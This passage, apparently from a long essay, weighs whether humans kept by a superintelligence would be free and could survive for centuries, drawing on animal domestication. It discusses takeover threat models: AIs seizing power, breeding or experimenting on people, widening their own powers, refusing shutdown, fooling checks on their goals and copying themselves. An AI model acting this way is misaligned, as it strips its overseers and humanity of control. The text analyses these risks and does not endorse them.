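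These figures are probably too high for the strictest programme, because the equation assumes that heritability and variation stay the same, and strong selection uses up variation. It can also cause inbreeding. *That's So Last Season*, a 2025 study of farmed Arctic foxes, found that after about a century of breeding for profitable traits, the foxes were inbred and less genetically varied than wild ones. People would be harder to test than foxes because they could work out what the keeper was looking for and pretend to have it. The keeper would then be selecting for skill at pretending as well as for docility.

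Gene editing would change human temperament faster than selective breeding. A breeder has to wait nearly thirty years for each generation, but an AI that knew which genes affect temperament could alter many of them in a single embryo. Thousands of genetic differences each have a tiny effect on personality, so the AI would need a vast amount of data to know which to change. It could collect that data if it kept millions of people under constant observation. Drugs and upbringing would work even faster, but the AI would have to repeat them for every child.

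The keeper could also be human. *AI 2027* borrows the term "conditioners" from C. S. Lewis, who feared that such people would be able to "cut out all posterity in what shape they please". The conditioners are the misaligned AIs in the scenario's race ending, and the committee of officials and executives who control the AIs in the other ending, where the AIs obey.

### What breeding leaves alone

Breeding animals to be calmer doesn't remove their other wants. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 review of fur farming, reports that domestication usually changes how readily an animal does something but not the underlying urge to do it. Farm pigs are less watchful and more tolerant of strangers than wild boar, but they are still strongly driven to build nests. Hens still want to perch and bathe in dust. When researchers bred red junglefowl, the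 wild ancestor of the chicken, to be less afraid of people, the birds became calmer and explored less, but wanted to perch and dust-bathe as much as before.

If people are similar, a keeper could breed them to accept its presence long before it bred out their wish to travel, raise their own children or run their own affairs. They might then be calm but still suffer from wants they no longer fought to satisfy. A keeper that needed only good behaviour would have no reason to breed out those wants, and an observer might mistake the calm for contentment.

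### Cattle and aurochs

A species can become very numerous by being useful to a keeper. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in total in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. The combined weight of humans and domesticated mammals has since grown to about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute, where the study's lead author works, puts the current weight of wild mammals on land and at sea at 60 million tonnes.

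| Group | Share of the weight of all mammals |
|---|---|
| Livestock and pets | 59% |
| of which cattle | 38% |
| Humans | 36% |
| Wild mammals | 5% |

According to Our World in Data, domesticated mammals outweigh wild ones almost twelve to one, and cattle alone outweigh people. If a species' success is measured by its numbers, cattle are one of the great successes of the last ten thousand years.

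A dairy cow can live for about twenty years, but farmers usually send her to slaughter at five or six, when her milk no longer pays for her feed. Breeders have produced meat chickens that reach selling weight in about six weeks, and many grow too fast for their legs to support them. Farmers decide when their animals mate, how long mothers stay with their young and when the animals die. None of these practices reduces the number of animals, and many increase it.

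The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in Poland in 1627. Its descendants thrive in number, with about one and a half billion cattle alive now, but no animal still lives as the aurochs did. A future with twenty billion humans could be similar, and we could not learn from their number how they felt or whether they had any aims of their own.

### Dogs and cats

Some domesticated animals have fared better. *Fear and Foxes* describes many animals as living with people in "mutually beneficial arrangements", and dogs and cats are the best examples. Dogs split from wolves at least 15,000 years ago (*Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes*). They guarded camps, hunted and later herded sheep, and people gave them food and shelter. Cats caught the mice that ate people's grain. There are now hundreds of millions of dogs and only a few hundred thousand wolves,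 and a well-kept dog is safer, better fed and probably happier than most wolves.

In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Jones (2026) compares the ways people might live with AI to the lives of different pets. Jones says the ancestors of dogs lingered near campfires for warmth and scraps without being forced to, and over generations gave up freedom for comfort. Cats gave up less, because they can still refuse or leave. A fish in a tank is at the other extreme, because somebody else has built its whole world and it stays healthy only while its keeper is both kind and competent.

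Even the happiest of these arrangements involves a lot of control. Owners neuter most pet cats in the United States, and they decide when to put a sick dog down. Breeders also select for the traits they want. The corgi's short legs, which come from a form of dwarfism, helped it nip at the heels of cattle and dodge their kicks, but the breed is prone to slipped discs.

Dogs did well for two reasons that may not carry over to humans and AIs. They could do things that people couldn't, such as follow a scent, and for thousands of years nobody could build a substitute. People also happen to like dogs, so they kept them even after most of that work was no longer needed. A superintelligence could build substitutes for people almost from the start, so whether humans lived well as its pets would depend mainly on whether it liked them roughly as they are.

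### How many people, and in what condition

A keeper's purpose determines how many people it needs, for how long, and how it treats them. The table compares the five purposes most often proposed. The numbers are rough guesses.

| Purpose | People needed | Condition the keeper wants | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | A hundred million or more at first | Fit, skilled and closely directed | Robots that can do manual work |
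| Backup | Perhaps millions, in separate settlements | Educated and able to improvise | Machines that have proved they can restart themselves |
| Study | Thousands to tens of thousands | Whatever the experiment requires | Answers, or simulations good enough to replace people |
| Entertainment | Anything from a few dozen upwards | Whatever amuses the keeper | Boredom, or a better show |
| Approval | As many as the keeper can feed | Pleased with everything | Possibly nothing |

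People working for an AI might be well paid at first. In *AI 2027*, displaced workers take very highly paid jobs in new industrial zones in 2028, building the robots that will replace them. The AI tells them exactly what to build through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By late 2029, few people still have anything to sell the robots, and some of those few find disused equipment and sell it to them for scrap.

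Those workers are free to stay at home, so the AI has to make the work attractive. An AI that owned its workers would treat them according to how hard they were to replace. Sugar planters in the eighteenth-century Caribbean often found it cheaper to buy newly enslaved Africans than to let enslaved women raise children, and deaths among the enslaved outnumbered births for generations. An AI that expected to replace its workers with robots soon would have a similar reason to work them hard and neglect their children.

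Being kept as a backup would probably give people the best lives of the five purposes, because they would need schooling, good health and practice at making decisions. Breeding them for docility would make them unfit for the role. The keeper would also want several settlements far apart, so that one epidemic or revolt couldn't ruin them all.

An AI that kept humans to study them would need relatively few. A random sample of about 9,600 is enough to estimate, to within one percentage point, what share of humans would behave in some way, whether the population is a million or eight billion. How the subjects lived would depend on what the AI was studying. It might leave a valley of people alone to study how societies develop, but to study grief it would have to cause people to grieve. It might also make its subjects as genetically alike as possible, so that it could compare treatments fairly.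 Laboratories do this with mice by mating brothers with sisters for at least twenty generations, until the animals are almost identical. The same process would take about 600 years with humans, though cloning could produce similar subjects in one generation.

An AI that kept humans to study them could later continue the study without living subjects by running copies of people from its records. Yudkowsky and Soares warn on the If Anyone Builds It website that the outcome would probably be horrible if an AI found humans the most fascinating thing there is.

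An AI that kept humans for entertainment, like one that kept them for study, might watch them for reasons unrelated to their welfare. Human audiences have enjoyed both fights to the death between men and animals in ancient Rome and the sight of pandas eating bamboo today. An AI that liked drama might find a contented village boring and cause a famine, while one that liked harmony might quietly remove everyone who argued. Either AI could also keep altering the people, as goldfish breeders did when they produced fish with bulging eyes and double tails.

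Approval is the one purpose that might never end, because an AI that wants approval for its own sake will still want more of it next century. But actual humans serve this purpose worst, as the creatures in the office illustrate. Those creatures would probably be happy, if they can feel anything, but an AI that only counted approvals would have no reason to keep any part of them that didn't help them approve. Over time it might replace them with simpler versions, until only a small brain and a button remained.

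Of the five purposes, labour and backup would most require people to stay as they are now, but an AI would probably stop needing people for these first. It could keep people for study, entertainment and approval for much longer, but it would have more reason to alter them or use copies instead.

### When the purpose lapses

When people no longer need an animal for its original job, its survival can depend on whether they want it for another reason. British cooks kept turnspit dogs, a small, short-legged breed, to run inside a wheel that turned meat over the fire. After machines took over the job in the nineteenth century, hardly anyone wanted the dogs for anything else, and the breed had disappeared by about 1900. Corgis also lost their work when farmers stopped walking cattle to market, but people had grown fond of them and kept them.

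A keeper with no further use for people could kill them, prevent them from having children, or leave them alone with enough land to live on. Leaving them alone would use the most resources, but still only a tiny share of those available to an AI spreading through space. An AI with even a slight fondness for humans might therefore choose this option. Those people would then be alive because their keeper cared about them, so a dependent stock could become a case of persistence by preference.

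By then, though, the people might not be much like the ones the AI first captured. Workers bred for obedience over ten generations might not know what to do with their freedom, or even want it. The AI could ask what they would prefer, but its breeding would have influenced their answer.

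## Whether humans kept by a benevolent AI would be free

Sparrow argues that humans would be slaves even if a superintelligence kept them alive for their own sake, cured their diseases, let them work and worship as they liked, and never bred them for docility. Their lives would still be far better than the life as pets that Minsky joked about.

### Power that nobody uses

Sparrow takes his account of freedom from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived an old tradition known as republicanism. For Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

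1. It has the capacity to interfere with the other party.
2. It can do so arbitrarily, meaning at its own pleasure and without having to respect the other party's interests as that party sees them.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other party is in a position to make.

None of these conditions requires actual interference. Pettit gives the example of a horse whose rider lets it wander. The horse isn't free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment. The second condition explains why Pettit can accept laws and taxes, since a democratic government constantly interferes with people but has to answer to them.

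Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument as a series of premises before disputing it. In simplified form, they are:

1. We should want to be free.
2. We are free only if nothing dominates us.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

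Many people would reject the second premise because they hold that you are free as long as nobody stops you from doing what you want, a view called negative liberty. By that standard, an AI that left people alone would leave them free. Sparrow answers that this view misses something familiar to anyone who has worked for a boss with the power to make their life miserable. Such employees learn to guess the boss's moods and avoid giving offence, even if the boss never does anything to them. People living under a superintelligence would likewise find it hard to make plans without worrying how it might react.

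### Hostage to reason

The fourth premise seems wrong if the AI interferes only for people's own good. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. He says power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". This requires that a government justify what it does in terms citizens accept, and that citizens be able to stop it if it fails to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it.

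A superintelligence could easily hold hearings on every decision and answer questions for as long as anyone wanted to ask them. But people couldn't stop it if they disliked the answers.

Pettit also offers an "eyeball test", which free citizens pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks people would fail it with a superintelligence, because they would have good reason to please it, as dogs please whoever feeds them. But the test relies on people accurately sensing how much power the other party has over them, which is doubtful here. Children raised by a perfectly gentle AI might feel no fear of it and still be unable to refuse it anything.

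### An AI that obeys, or can't turn against people

A friendly AI might do only what people asked. People would debate and vote, and the AI would carry out their decisions like a civil servant. Sparrow sees some merit in this idea, since people can certainly use AI as a tool. But he points out that the literature on superintelligence assumes a superintelligent AI could defeat any attempt to limit its power, in which case it would obey only as long as it wanted to.

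Sparrow argues that even if developers could guarantee that an AI would always want to act in human interests, it would still dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. Freedom would require an AI that *couldn't* act against human interests, presumably because its design made the desire impossible. He doubts that a mind with such limits would count as a genuine agent, or that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives forever would also be dangerous, because its idea of human interests might differ from people's own.

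Luck has a good reply to the first doubt. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them any less of an agent.

Sparrow's answer about the guaranteed AI is also less convincing than the rest of his case. If nothing could ever make the AI want to harm people, it is hard to see why they should fear its strength. He concedes that this example pushes republican ideas about freedom to their limits. Some critics of Pettit raise a similar problem about ordinary life, where your neighbours could always overpower you if enough of them joined together. A republican can answer that your neighbours aren't organised to do this, and that the police would try to stop them. But a superintelligence could overpower people without having to organise anyone, and no police force could stop it.

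### Gods and parents

Luck's main objection is that Sparrow's argument would apply equally to God. An all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, and humans could never remove him. Sparrow holds that benevolence doesn't remove domination, so God would dominate humans despite being perfectly good. Anyone persuaded by Sparrow should therefore hope that there is no God, not even one who never intervenes.

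Luck would rather give up the first premise, and he describes two futures to show why. In both, humans use a friendly superintelligence to transform themselves, become decadent and decide to attack any alien civilisation that might build a superintelligence of its own. In one future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humans destroy or enslave all other intelligent life. In the other, the AI stops them. Luck prefers the second future, even though the AI in it dominates humanity. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while somebody is still able to stop them for the right reasons.

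His other example is parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive children of care and intimacy that matter more.

The story about the aliens shows that somebody should prevent a massacre, but not that the same power should extend to how people marry, farm or bring up their families. Parents' power also ends when their children grow up, and until then a court can take it away. Humans would never outgrow a superintelligence's power, and they would have no court to appeal to. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler. People who hope for God also assume that he is perfectly good, but they have no reason to assume that about an AI built by a company.

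Luck does show that freedom isn't the only thing worth wanting, and Sparrow partly agrees. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he wants them to see the prospect as a threat rather than a promise.

### Whether the wisest should rule

Plato thought the wisest people should govern everyone else, an arrangement the political scientist Robert Dahl called guardianship. Dahl objected that no group had ever shown the knowledge and virtue needed to rule this way. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that a superintelligence might have the knowledge, so opponents of guardianship would need another argument. One comes from the philosopher David Estlund, who holds that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to be in charge. Your doctor knows more about your health than you do but can't force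 you to take medicine.

Rost considers good results the best argument for rule by AI. If an AI governed much better than people could, that might be enough to justify its rule. But people would need a way to check the results without relying on the AI. Suppose it reported that human happiness had risen by 10%. People would have to know whether the measure still tracked happiness, and perhaps only the AI could tell. This is less of a problem with central banks, because legislators can see the inflation figures, question the bankers and replace them.

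When an ordinary institution dominates people, they can rewrite its powers or dismiss its officials. Rost argues that these remedies fail when the domination comes from an AI's greater ability. He suggests that any workable arrangement would probably need several AIs to check one another. That could stop one AI from acting on a whim, but humans would be safe only while the AIs disagreed.

### A good life without control

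Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that people would want to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time". Bostrom defends a life of ease more carefully in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, where he considers what people would live for if machines did everything better. He thinks they could still have pleasure, rich experiences, activities they enjoyed for their own sake, and goals they set themselves or one another. People still play chess, for example, even though computers have beaten the best players for decades.

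Bostrom mainly asks about purpose, so he doesn't answer Sparrow's worry about power. But if he is right, losing control wouldn't have to make life empty. Most people already have very little say in how their country is run, and many have lived contentedly under emperors, although those emperors had to fear a revolt and a superintelligence would not.

### A catastrophe in which nobody dies

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy that potential, but so could a world in which everyone survives and humans can never again choose their own future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls this outcome permanent disempowerment only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. Letting AIs run a country wouldn't qualify if voters could still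 dismiss them.

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for a very long time. By the same reasoning, permanent disempowerment could be worse than a war that killed 99% of people, even if nobody died, because humanity might never recover.

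The numbers can be extreme. If eight billion people lived on Earth for another billion years, and each lived to 100, there would be about 8 × 10¹⁶ of them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that the reachable universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ human lives, nearly all of them run on computers. The people on Earth would be

8 × 10¹⁶ / 10⁵⁸ = 8 × 10⁻⁴²

of that total. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible would therefore see a well-kept Earth as hardly better than extinction, if the AI did nothing of value with everything else. But if the AI filled other galaxies with happy minds, the same person might be quite satisfied, whether or not the humans on Earth were free. Sparrow would object to both futures equally.

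Other philosophers think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. Jan Narveson, for example, saw no duty to keep humanity going if people freely stopped having children. On this view, it would be monstrous for an AI to kill eight billion people, but one that took good care of them might do little harm. Philosophers have several other reasons for caring about extinction, which also lead to different verdicts on a life without control.

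| Why extinction matters | If an AI kills everyone | If people live well without control |
|---|---|---|
| It causes suffering and early deaths | The worst possible disaster | Little is lost |
| It prevents vast numbers of happy lives | Far worse than the deaths alone | Nearly as bad, unless the AI creates happy lives elsewhere |
| It ends music, friendship, jokes and family life | All of these are lost | Most could continue |
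| It removes beings who can take moral responsibility | All human responsibility ends | People answer only for small matters |
| It would be an improvement, if it came about without harm | The killing is terrible, but the empty world is better | Worse than dying out peacefully |

How someone ranks these outcomes affects how much risk they should accept. Let extinction be worth 0, let humans running their own affairs be worth 1, and let *v* be the value of being kept well. Suppose people could either accept a kind keeper for certain or try to stay in charge, with a chance *p* of success and extinction if they fail. Trying is better when

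*p* > *v*

Someone who cares mostly about people now alive might set *v* at 0.9 and refuse to try at odds of 80%, while someone who uses Bostrom's total and expects the AI to waste the rest of the universe would try at almost any odds. Both could call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe, so we can't infer their choices from that label.

### Births, departures and changes of mind

Even a kind AI would eventually have to decide how to handle the size of the human population. If eight billion people increased by 1% a year, there would be about 158 billion of them after three centuries. An AI that had set aside only the Earth for people would have to limit births, find more room or let people go hungry. If it limited the population to ten billion, people could still be free on Pettit's account of freedom, provided they had voted for the limit and could repeal it. They would be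 unfree if the AI could overrule the vote, even if the limit was the same and the AI always did as they asked.

Leaving raises a similar problem. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit as saying that freedom requires "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less without cost. A kind AI might give any group that wanted independence a spaceship and a star of its own. But if the AI's probes had already spread through the surrounding galaxies, the settlers would still be within its reach. The AI would also have a reason to watch them, because they might build a rival superintelligence. The settlers would have more room and much more privacy, but they would be free only if the AI lost its power to follow them.

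It is hardest to tell whether people would be free to change their aims, because an AI that taught their children and recommended their books could shape what they wanted without lying. The clearest test would come if people decided they no longer wanted a keeper. An AI that agreed to shut itself down would be treating their wishes as final, though shutting down might expose them to the next ambitious AI. An AI that refused might be protecting them, as in Luck's story, but its refusal would show them that the AI was in charge.

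### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should willingly hand such power to machines. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, for the news site Axios, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, insisting on driving yourself puts lives at risk, and that the same might later be true of refusing to let AI prevent disasters.

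Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei said that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he imagined one possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

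Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Musk said again that he expects humans to be "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence.

In a Harvard lecture in October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticised what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that AI would end up running companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry expect this because they think it is inevitable, whether or not they like it. Ball rejected this view, noting that people who held it five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. But he conceded that many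 basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned if companies run entirely by AI began to beat human competitors.

Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, where faster decisions don't justify giving up self-government. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI*, quotes him as calling government by AI "a terrible idea". Altman had used the same words that month about a gradual handover.

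The two men therefore agree in principle, and Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely argues more fundamentally that building machines that replace people can't be democratic, because nobody voted for them or would if given the chance.

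Amodei's distinction works well for cars, but less well for an AI that allocates hospital beds or public money, since much of governing consists of tasks like these. Rost describes three ways an AI with limited powers could gain more. Legislators might see it doing one job well and lawfully give it another. It might exceed its powers in an emergency, and people might approve afterwards because its actions had worked. Or its job might be inseparable from neighbouring ones, as when managing hospital beds requires managing ambulances, then roads. The result could be gradual disempowerment in which voters had approved nearly every step.

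By Sparrow's standard, people's freedom depends on whether they could take those jobs back. They can still take back driving, at least while some of them remember how to drive. Amodei comes closer to this concern when he says that AIs may need limits on how freely they build their successors, because people could otherwise lose the ability to keep up.

A handover that people couldn't reverse would be hard to justify even if everyone voted for it. John Stuart Mill argued that nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom once to give it up for good. The voters would also be giving up the freedom of people not yet born.

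## Whether survival could last for centuries

An AI that spared everyone on the day it took power would have to keep sparing people for about ten more generations before humans had lasted three centuries. A danger that looks small in any one year becomes large over that time. If humans have the same chance *r* of dying out every year, their chance of lasting 300 years is

(1 − *r*)³⁰⁰

| Chance of extinction each year | Chance of lasting 300 years | Chance of lasting 3,000 years |
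|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 300 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | Practically none |

To have a 90% chance of lasting three centuries, humans would need a yearly risk below about 1 in 2,850.

The risk of extinction probably wouldn't stay constant. Suppose it started at 1% a year and halved every twenty years, perhaps because AIs resolved their conflicts or people spread to other planets. Humans would then have roughly a 75% chance of lasting three centuries, and almost the same chance of lasting three million years. Over very long periods, survival depends more on whether the risk keeps falling than on how high it starts.

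An average yearly risk can also make long-term survival look less likely than it is. Suppose you think an AI is equally likely to be perfectly safe forever or to carry a 1% risk of human extinction every year. The average risk is 0.5% a year, and a constant risk of that size would give humans a 22% chance of lasting 300 years. But the two cases together give them a 52% chance, nearly all of it from the case where the AI is safe.

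What pushes the risk up or down depends on whether people govern themselves or an AI keeps them.

| Danger | People who govern themselves | People whom an AI keeps |
|---|---|---|
| AIs' goals change | Serious if AIs enforce their laws | They could lose everything at once |
| AIs compete | AIs might outgrow people's defences | A harsher rival might replace the keeper |
| People have few children | Their numbers shrink | The keeper can make up the numbers |
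| People choose to become something else | The rest could lose their political power | The keeper decides whether to allow it |

### Goals that stay fixed

Past rulers couldn't control the distant future because they died and their successors wanted different things. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove this limit. He draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, in which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how an institution might last indefinitely.

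A government would write a constitution and train an AI with the goal of enforcing it. It would give this AI enough power to do so, for example by building every police and military robot to obey the constitution. It would then store copies of the AI in several places. As the working AIs learned and changed, the government's system would reload an original copy to check that their goals had not changed. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

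Keeping the copies safe would be easy. If ten copies each had an independent 1% chance of destruction in a year, and the survivors replaced any lost copies, the chance of losing all ten in a given year would be 10⁻²⁰. Every copy would still share any flaw in the original, though.

It would be harder to keep the goals intact while the AI improved itself. Suppose an AI replaced itself with a better version every day for 300 years. For a 90% chance that the last version still wanted to spare people, each replacement could have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of losing that wish. Comparing every version with the original, instead of with the version before it, would stop small changes from adding up. But if the original did the checking, later versions might be far more intelligent and could fool it. The original might also have to judge cases its makers never imagined, such as whether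 a city of uploads counts as human.

MacAskill thinks rulers could start with much less than perfect control. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods kept doubling, the first five would total 310 years. A government with a 90% chance of lasting through each period would have a 59% chance of lasting through all five.

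These methods would preserve bad goals as well as good ones. An AI whose goal was human flourishing could keep its goal for a million years, and so could an AI whose goal was to experiment on people. MacAskill also points out that a dictator could design subjects who would never rebel, achieving in one generation what selective breeding would take many to do. People who govern themselves might benefit most from a treaty with AIs, if both sides could verify it and AIs on both sides enforced it. They could also hold territory if defending it stayed much easier than attacking it. MacAskill suggests that this might be true of whole star systems, in which case whoever settled one first might keep it indefinitely.

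Finnveden and his co-authors use "lock-in" to mean only that far fewer outcomes remain likely than before. So it could be certain that AIs would stay in power but still uncertain whether they would keep any humans alive.

### Whether selection favours ruthless AIs

Many competing AIs might not be able to keep their goals fixed. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection will shape them whatever their makers intend. Natural selection requires individuals that differ, later versions that resemble earlier ones, and some kinds that spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AIs to meet all three conditions, because companies will adapt them to different jobs, build new ones from old ones, and copy whichever do best.

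By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that helps an AI's own kind spread at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made males spare all cubs wouldn't last long. Similarly, an AI instructed never to break the law has fewer options than one instructed not to get caught, so it will sometimes lose business. Even if some developers build AIs that care about people, Hendrycks expects less caring AIs to outcompete them.

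He also expects this to happen quickly, because AIs might rewrite their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. At a thousand changes an hour for 300 years, the one-in-a-million limit above would shrink to about one in 25 billion.

How fast ruthless AIs would win depends on how much kindness slows an AI's growth. Suppose that kind AIs own 99% of everything and ruthless ones own 1%, but the ruthless ones' wealth grows faster by a fraction *s* each year. The two groups would own equal amounts after

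ln 99 / *s* ≈ 4.6 / *s* years

| Ruthless AIs' yearly advantage | Years until they own half |
|---|---|
| 5% | 92 |
| 1% | 460 |
| 0.1% | 4,600 |
| One billionth | 4.6 billion |

Once AIs had spread into space, leaving the Earth alone would hardly slow their growth. If it slowed them by a billionth a year, selection would take about as long as the Earth has existed to weed out the AIs that did so. But an AI that refused to kill people might also refuse to lie, steal or attack other AIs, which could put it at a much greater disadvantage. AIs that stayed on Earth would also gain more by taking people's land than AIs with other planets to build on. Selection is therefore most dangerous to humans while AIs are still crowded together on Earth, as in the race to expand that Christiano fears.

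In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that selection doesn't always favour selfishness. Dog breeders have selected many breeds for meekness and obedience, and people often kill dogs that attack humans or stop those dogs from breeding. Dogs meet all of Hendrycks's conditions, but the outcome is nearly the opposite of what he fears, because humans choose which dogs reproduce. Humans also choose which AIs to copy and release. Some AIs could still be dangerous, since an army might select the most lethal ones, just as some breeders select fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be a grave danger if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time.

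The comparison with dogs becomes much less reassuring after a takeover, because humans would no longer control which AIs were copied. Boudry and Friederich also argue that intelligent AIs could plan their own evolution, copy good ideas from one another and design successors from scratch, so blind selection would shape them less. That argument would still apply after a takeover. An AI that saw competition eroding its values would have good reason to stop it. A single AI in charge of everything could probably do so, but many rivals would need an agreement they could enforce. Hendrycks acknowledges that worldwide coordination could prevent the struggle he describes.

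The argument resumed in 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI". According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, Szathmáry warned that such AI might "replace or at least dominate humans". The three want humans to keep complete control over how AIs reproduce. They distinguish AIs that people breed from AIs that evolve in the open. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find this distinction useful but say regulators need a way to measure when an AI has become able to evolve.

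Boudry answered that today's AIs are still thoroughly domesticated. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can fail too, because people can judge a very complex AI only by its behavior, and tests may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and broken into other computers to do it. They accept that evolution didn't produce this ability, but think it could let evolution begin.

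Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, supports a ban on releasing AIs that copy themselves, but draws some comfort from biology, where parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and arms races between species rarely end with one side winning for good. He expects people to use tame AIs to hunt feral ones. The comparison with parasites seems weak, because a parasite that killed every host would die too. AIs that could run their own mines and factories would not need humans, so they would be more like farmers clearing a forest. Tame AIs could help, but people would then depend on them staying tame for centuries.

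### Whether machines would make the Earth unliveable

Some writers go further and argue that machines would eventually destroy all life on Earth whatever goals they started with. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to this theory, contends that nobody could build a self-sufficient world of machines that was compatible with life. (The "substrate" is the physical material of a body or machine.) The five steps below roughly summarize the nine-step argument in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*

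1. An AI can't foresee every effect of repairing, upgrading and copying its parts.
2. Some unforeseen changes will make certain parts better at growing or copying themselves.
3. Those parts will spread, because stopping all of them would take more control than any system can have.
4. Machines and living things need different conditions. Making computer chips, for example, involves temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person.
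5. Over time, machines will therefore change the Earth to suit themselves, and everything alive will die.

The post compares the rogue parts to cancer. The immune system destroys most cancerous cells, but some resist it and kill the body they grew in.

Supporters and critics agree that the argument depends mostly on its third step, which the post makes plausible but doesn't try to prove. According to the post, small errors in an AI's picture of the world might grow, as they do in predictions of the paths of three bodies orbiting one another. One reader replied that only an incompetent superintelligence would let this happen within any period that mattered. Another objected that people already run some systems with very low failure rates, so small errors don't have to build up until everything fails.

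The third step also seems to require more control than an AI would need. Suppose each rogue part makes *R* copies of itself, on average, before the AI finds and removes it. If *R* is less than one, an outbreak that starts with one rogue part will die out after producing an average of 1/(1 − *R*) rogue parts in total, including the first, which is two when *R* is a half. The AI can miss many errors and still be safe, as long as it removes them faster than they spread. Large animals manage something similar. Bowhead whales have far more cells than people and can live for two centuries, yet cancer doesn't seem to kill them more often than it kills people.

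In a discussion under *The Control Problem*, another essay defending the theory, a critic suggested that machines could use the rest of the solar system instead of Earth. Remmelt Ellen, who wrote the essay, answered that this was like expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island. He argued that some machines would stay, and that a few more decades of them would be enough to end human civilisation. The critic then asked why India still has cows, which its Hindu majority could eat but has refused to for centuries. Another reader suggested that the custom helps poor families, who can keep a cow without owning land because it may graze on other people's. Ellen rejected the comparison because his argument is about machines that sustain themselves.

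India's cows show that a stronger species can hold back for many generations, but the reader's explanation suggests that restraint may last longer when it is useful. Although the theory identifies a real pressure on machines, its supporters haven't shown that machines must give in to it or how long the process would take. If they are right, the process would kill both humans who govern themselves and those kept alive by machines. Waste heat from ordinary industrial growth could also kill both groups, much sooner and without any evolution.

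### Ten generations of small families

Humans could also dwindle without any machine harming them. A population keeps its size, leaving migration aside, if women have about 2.1 children each. The United Nations put the world average at about 2.2 in 2024, but roughly two-thirds of people live in countries below 2.1. In the United States the figure is about 1.6, which makes each generation about three-quarters the size of the last. If the whole world settled at that level, the population after ten generations would be

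8 billion × 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 450 million

or about as many people as were alive in 1500. At South Korea's 2024 rate of 0.75 children per woman, each generation would be only 36% as large as the last, and the world would have about 270,000 people after ten.

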